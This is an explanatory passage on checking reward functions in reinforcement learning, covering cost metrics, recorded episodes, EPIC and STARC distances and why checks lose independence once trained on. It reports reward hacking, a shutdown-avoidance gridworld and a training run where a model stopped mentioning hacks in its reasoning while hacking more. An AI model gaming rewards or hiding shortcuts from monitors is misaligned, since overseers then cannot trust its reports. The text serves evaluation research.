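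PPOLag stayed within the limit in 23 of 24 cases but rarely earned the most reward. P3O more often had the highest return of any safe algorithm, but it broke the limit in seven cases. Reporting return and violations separately lets users decide how much return a violation is worth, which a single combined score would have to fix in advance.

A policy can avoid many more hazards while giving up little return. In one recorded episode of a navigation task, PPO reached 33 goals by cutting straight through hazards, while CRPO, a safe reinforcement-learning algorithm, went around most of them and still reached 31. A comparison based on return alone would favour PPO despite the hazards it crossed.

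A mean cost can hide rare disasters, just as a mean return can. If nine episodes in ten have a cost of zero and the tenth has a cost of 200, the mean is 20 and the policy counts as safe. The cost also covers only the harms that someone listed. In the benchmark's block-pushing task, the agent incurs a cost when it touches a hazard itself, but not when it pushes the block through one. If the hazard stood for a fire and the block for a crate of chemicals, the cost would miss the main danger.

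### Watching recorded episodes

A person watching a recording can notice harms that nobody thought to measure. Watching can also expose a fault in the hidden score. One gridworld has a tile that shuts the agent down half the time, and a button that disables the shutdown. Leike and colleagues want agents neither to seek nor to avoid interruption, so the hidden score, R*, counts the reward only in episodes without one. They describe this as an imperfect approximation.

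Qwen3-235B-Thinking, a version of Qwen3 that reasons at length before acting, got a hidden score of 41.27 in this environment, close to the maximum, although its visible reward was −1.64. Çağatan and Zhao read its reasoning and found that it had mistaken the shutdown tile for an object to collect, and that after the tile stopped it, it concluded that it had picked the object up. The hidden score made the model seem to accept being shut down, but a model that understood the tile might have behaved differently.

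Recordings also showed why GPT-5-mini scored low in a boat race, where the agent should follow arrows around a circuit. The model kept stepping onto one arrow and back off it. Çağatan and Zhao call this reward hacking, but the loop earned 9.43 points of visible reward, while Qwen3-235B-Thinking earned 24.07 by completing laps. A policy that also does badly on the visible reward is closer to an ordinary failure to learn.

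Watching episodes takes time, so evaluators see only a sample. If a policy exploits its reward in 1% of episodes, an evaluator who watches 20 randomly chosen recordings has an 82% chance of seeing no exploit. Exploits that earn high reward are more common among the episodes with the highest returns, so it makes sense to watch those as well as a random sample. Viewers can also be fooled, as the judges were when a robot hand hovered in front of the camera and seemed to grasp an object.

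### Comparing reward functions directly

All of these checks need a trained policy. EPIC, the method of Gleave and colleagues, compares two reward functions without one. It first removes differences due to reward shaping. Each reward R(s, a, s′), for a move from state s to state s′ by action a, becomes

R(s, a, s′) + γm(s′) − m(s) − γM,

where m(x) is the mean reward for random moves out of state x, and M is the mean of m over all states. Shaping based on a potential changes these terms by amounts that cancel. EPIC then computes the correlation ρ between the two adjusted reward functions over a chosen sample of moves. The distance between them is

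√((1 − ρ)/2),

which is 0 for rewards that differ only by shaping and scale, and 1 for exact opposites.

In a task with a single decision, shaping can only add a constant, which correlation ignores anyway. Suppose the agent picks one of three options and each counts equally:

| Option | True reward | Proxy X | Proxy Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 8 | 10 |
| B | 8 | 10 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| EPIC distance from the true reward | | 0.19 | 0.76 |

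An agent trained on Y picks A, the best option, and an agent trained on X picks B, so a test of the trained policies would favour Y. If A later becomes unavailable, the agent trained on Y switches to C and earns nothing, while the agent trained on X still earns 8. EPIC rates X as much closer because it takes all three options into account.

Gleave and colleagues prove that if the EPIC distance between two reward functions is small, the best policy under one is close to the best under the other. The guarantee is weaker when policies often make moves that are rare in the sample used to compute the distance. EPIC also gives weight to moves that the environment doesn't allow, so the distance can be large even when two reward functions affect every policy identically.

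STARC, a family of distances that Skalse and others introduced in 2023, uses the environment's transition dynamics to compare a proxy reward with the true reward. It removes the differences that can't affect the ranking of policies, rescales both rewards to the same size and measures how far apart they are. Skalse and others proved that switching to a policy that the proxy scores higher can lower the true return by at most a fixed multiple of the distance. They also proved that when the distance is large, some switch of this kind lowers the true return substantially. The proofs assume finitely many states and actions, and the multiple depends on the environment, so a small distance doesn't guarantee a small loss.

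The trajectory alignment coefficient measures how similarly two reward functions rank whole episodes. An evaluator ranks a set of episodes by their returns under each function, counts the pairs that the two rankings put in the same order, subtracts the pairs in opposite orders, and divides by the total number of pairs. The result ranges from −1 to 1. *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* uses it to test learned rewards for pandemic rules, insulin doses and highway driving, with 500 episodes from the same starting state.

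The choice of episodes limits what the coefficient can show. In that paper, the episodes come from policies at various stages of training on the true reward, so they may not include behavior that an agent would discover by exploiting the learned reward. If the two rewards rank all 500 episodes identically, the coefficient is 1. Adding one episode that the learned reward ranks first and the true reward ranks last lowers the coefficient only to 0.992, even though an agent trained on the learned reward would try to repeat that episode.

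All three methods need a trustworthy reference. For the coefficient, this can be a person's ranking of the episodes instead of the true reward, but EPIC and STARC need a complete reward function. Someone who had one could usually train on it directly, so these distances are most useful for testing reward-learning methods on tasks where the true reward is known. They can also compare two untrusted rewards. A large distance then shows that at least one is wrong, but a small distance may mean only that both contain the same mistake.

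### When the check becomes a target

The main objection to outside measures is that they stop being independent once designers train on them or use them to choose between policies, because a policy can then score well by exploiting the measure's errors. For example, most of the safe algorithms in the comparison above trained on the cost, so their low costs show that they met the stated limit but are not independent evidence that the policies are safe.

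A training run at Google shows how this can happen. Developers can read the reasoning that a language model writes before its answer, which sometimes reveals that the model is taking a shortcut. In this run, the training process could see the written reasoning too, which put pressure on the model to stop mentioning shortcuts there. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026):

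| Measure | Change during training |
|---|---|
| Terms related to hacking in the reasoning | Down 61% |
| Signs of hacking in the solutions | Up 26% |
| Share of hacks that the reasoning didn't mention | From 11.2% to 36.4% |

If the signs in the solutions are a fair guide to the number of hacks, there were 126 hacks at the end for every 100 at the start, and the number that went unmentioned rose from about 11 to 46. Someone who read only the reasoning would have thought hacking had become much rarer.

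The run was small and not part of any production model's training. In a comparable run where the training process had no access to the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed about constant, which suggests that the pressure on the reasoning caused the fall in the first run.

Training policies to pass a check makes the check less reliable than using it only to reject policies. Suppose 10 of 100 policies exploit their reward, and a check catches 8 of them. If the designers discard those 8, 2 of the remaining 92 are still bad, so the share of bad policies falls from 10% to about 2%. If the designers instead train the 8 further until they pass, and half of them learn to evade the check, 6 of the 100 policies are bad and the check catches none of them. In both cases every remaining policy passes, so the designers need a different check to tell the two cases apart.

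Repeatedly using a check to reject policies can gradually make it part of training. A team that changes its reward or algorithm after every failed check, and stops at the first pass, is searching for a method that passes, much as a training algorithm searches for a policy. To keep at least one check independent, the team can set it aside before training, use it only on the final policy, and replace it if the result leads to further changes.
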